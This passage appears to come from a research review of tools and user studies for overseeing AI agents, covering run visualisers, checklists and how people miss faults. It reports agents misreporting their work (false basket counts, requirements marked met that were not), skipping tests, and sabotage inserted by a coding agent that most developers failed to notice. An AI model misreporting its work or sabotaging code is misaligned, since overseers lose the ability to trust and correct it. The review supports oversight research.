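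In the example, a developer examined five attempts to rebalance an investment portfolio, none of which had succeeded. Several runs were stuck looking up prices. According to the log, the agent had opened the same websites repeatedly until a reCAPTCHA test, meant to keep out automated visitors, blocked it. Runs that switched to fetching the data with a script got further. The developer suggested that the system detect such loops and change its approach sooner.

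This developer had also helped design InconLens. Five other experts tried it on the same case and praised it, but the study did not compare the tool with ordinary logs, so it can't show how much faster or more accurately they worked with it.

### Spotting edits without tests

*Agent ATO* (Kawamoto, Higo and Kula, 2026) makes a simpler comparison, between the kinds of action in a run. It draws each step as a small rectangle, in order from left to right. Four copies of this row each highlight one kind of action: searching for files, reading them, editing them, or running something, such as a test. A graph underneath shows how much text each step used. The rectangles don't show how long each step took, so unlike AgentGUI's overview, they can't show where the time went.

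The researchers ran one agent ten times on a bug that reset the order of an album in Immich, a photo library. In one attempt, yellow rectangles, which mark test runs, repeatedly followed red ones, which mark edits. Another attempt tried a similar fix, but no yellow rectangles followed its edits, so the agent had finished without testing its changes. Someone reading only the final code would not have seen this difference.

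One example of the text graph covers ten runs on a bug in Metabase, a data analysis program. Two of the runs used a lot of text, one because the agent reconsidered the same options at length and the other because it opened very large files. The first problem calls for telling the agent to settle on an option, and the second for having it read only part of a file.

Kawamoto and colleagues did not check whether the repairs worked, so the untested repair may have been correct. They selected these runs as examples. They have not measured how accurately their rules classify the steps, and they have not yet run a user study.

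Readers can also take too much reassurance from a yellow rectangle. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some developers treat test results as guarantees that code is correct. The timeline shows that a test ran after an edit, but not whether the test covered the changed code.

### Branching from an earlier step

VibeTrace, described in *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026), is the only one of the three comparison tools that also lets the user change the run. It draws a run as a branching diagram in which each node is an action. Actions that took longer have larger nodes, and failed actions are red. The user can restart from any earlier node with a new instruction, and the old branch stays on the screen for comparison.

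One user asked an agent to build a web app that suggests meals. The agent chose a visual style without asking, and the user disliked it. He restarted from the step just before the building began, which kept their earlier discussion of the app's features and avoided having to repair a finished design. This time he told the agent to agree on a style with him first. The agent asked him several questions, and the new version suited him better.

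VibeTrace also turns such corrections into written advice for later tasks. On 20 benchmark tasks, each run five times, the success rate rose from 65% to 68% with this advice. That is three extra successes in 100 runs, which could easily be chance.

The evidence for the display itself is better. Twenty people answered ten questions about excerpts from real runs, half with VibeTrace and half with an ordinary text log. With VibeTrace, they were right 95% of the time and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the log. As in the AgentGUI study, they answered set questions about finished work and did not have to decide whether to step in.

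### Noticing a fault and acting on it

Other studies suggest that a clearer display does not always lead to better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) first compared three ways of summarising a run by an agent that looks things up on the web. Participants noticed wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake, since the steps can be sensible even when the agent has misread a price.

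The researchers then built the checklist into a full interface and tested it with 12 new people.

| | Original display | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface saved time but hardly changed accuracy, and it made people more confident when they were wrong. The green ticks beside requirements may have contributed to this misplaced confidence, because they appeared whenever the agent recorded a requirement as met, even if it wasn't.

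*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people correct an agent's code. The 36 participants each completed six programming tasks with an agent. In two, the agent's code had a hidden fault but passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only the basics. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 faults. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

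A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came right after one with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code.

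*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that a common screen layout, with the agent's written plan on one side and its live actions on the other, divided people's attention. Participants concentrated on working out what the agent was doing, so they were more likely to miss manipulative features of the website it was using.

### Watching several agents

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who run several coding agents at once, most often three. The developers forgot what they had asked each agent to do, and sometimes found that one had been waiting for an answer while they watched another.

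The researchers built ParallelPilot to reduce this burden. Before work starts, it warns the user if two tasks would change the same file. Each agent then has a card with a one-line summary, which turns yellow and blinks when the agent needs an answer. In a study of 16 developers doing short tasks, ParallelPilot raised the rate of completed tasks by 63%. Participants also reported less effort in keeping track of the agents, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent. A developer alerted by a blinking card still has to understand the agent's code to give a good answer.

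That understanding may depend more on programming skill than on practice with agents. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. If so, developers who delegate most of their programming could become worse at checking the agents' work.

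Few people will read every step. The eight experienced users who tried VibeTrace on whole projects mostly went to the diagram with a particular question, found the relevant steps and ignored the rest. This saves time, but it won't reveal a fault that nobody thought to ask about.

### Errors in summaries and reasoning text

Someone who reads selectively relies on short descriptions, which a language model often writes. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tests, an agent ordering a pizza recorded that it had added three items to the basket when the basket contained only two, and the participant believed the record.

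Language models can also accept too many such claims when they check them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether logs supported the claims in agents' reports, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 66 of the claims, and the human reader rejected 37 of those. Simple text matching could not settle these claims, so they were probably harder than average. Still, the result is a reason for caution with InconLens, which uses a model to judge whether each run reached a milestone. Its makers acknowledge the risk and let users open the original log behind each judgement.

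In one case from the VibeTrace study, a user examined a long run that had failed to produce a web page. The display showed three red nodes, which marked recorded failures. The first, a search limit, turned out to be harmless. He then opened the final node and read the agent's summary, which attributed the other two failures to a missing tool for writing files. This explanation was the agent's own, but a user could check it by granting the tool and restarting from that step.

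An agent's reasoning text needs the same caution. It may be missing or incomplete. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any separate reasoning, and the typical passage was 40 characters long, which suggests that the software had shortened it. Even a full text may not describe what led the model to act, as when Claude explained an addition by a method it had not used. AgentGUI shows reasoning and actions in one feed, which makes it easy to assume that the reasoning caused the actions. Agent ATO instead shows only what the agent did, and its makers say they do not aim to infer hidden intentions.

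As with Docent, a user can test a suspected reason by changing something and restarting the run, but one restart proves little, because an agent can behave differently on identical input. Restarting adds a new branch to the diagram, but it can't undo actions such as sending an email or deleting a customer's data.
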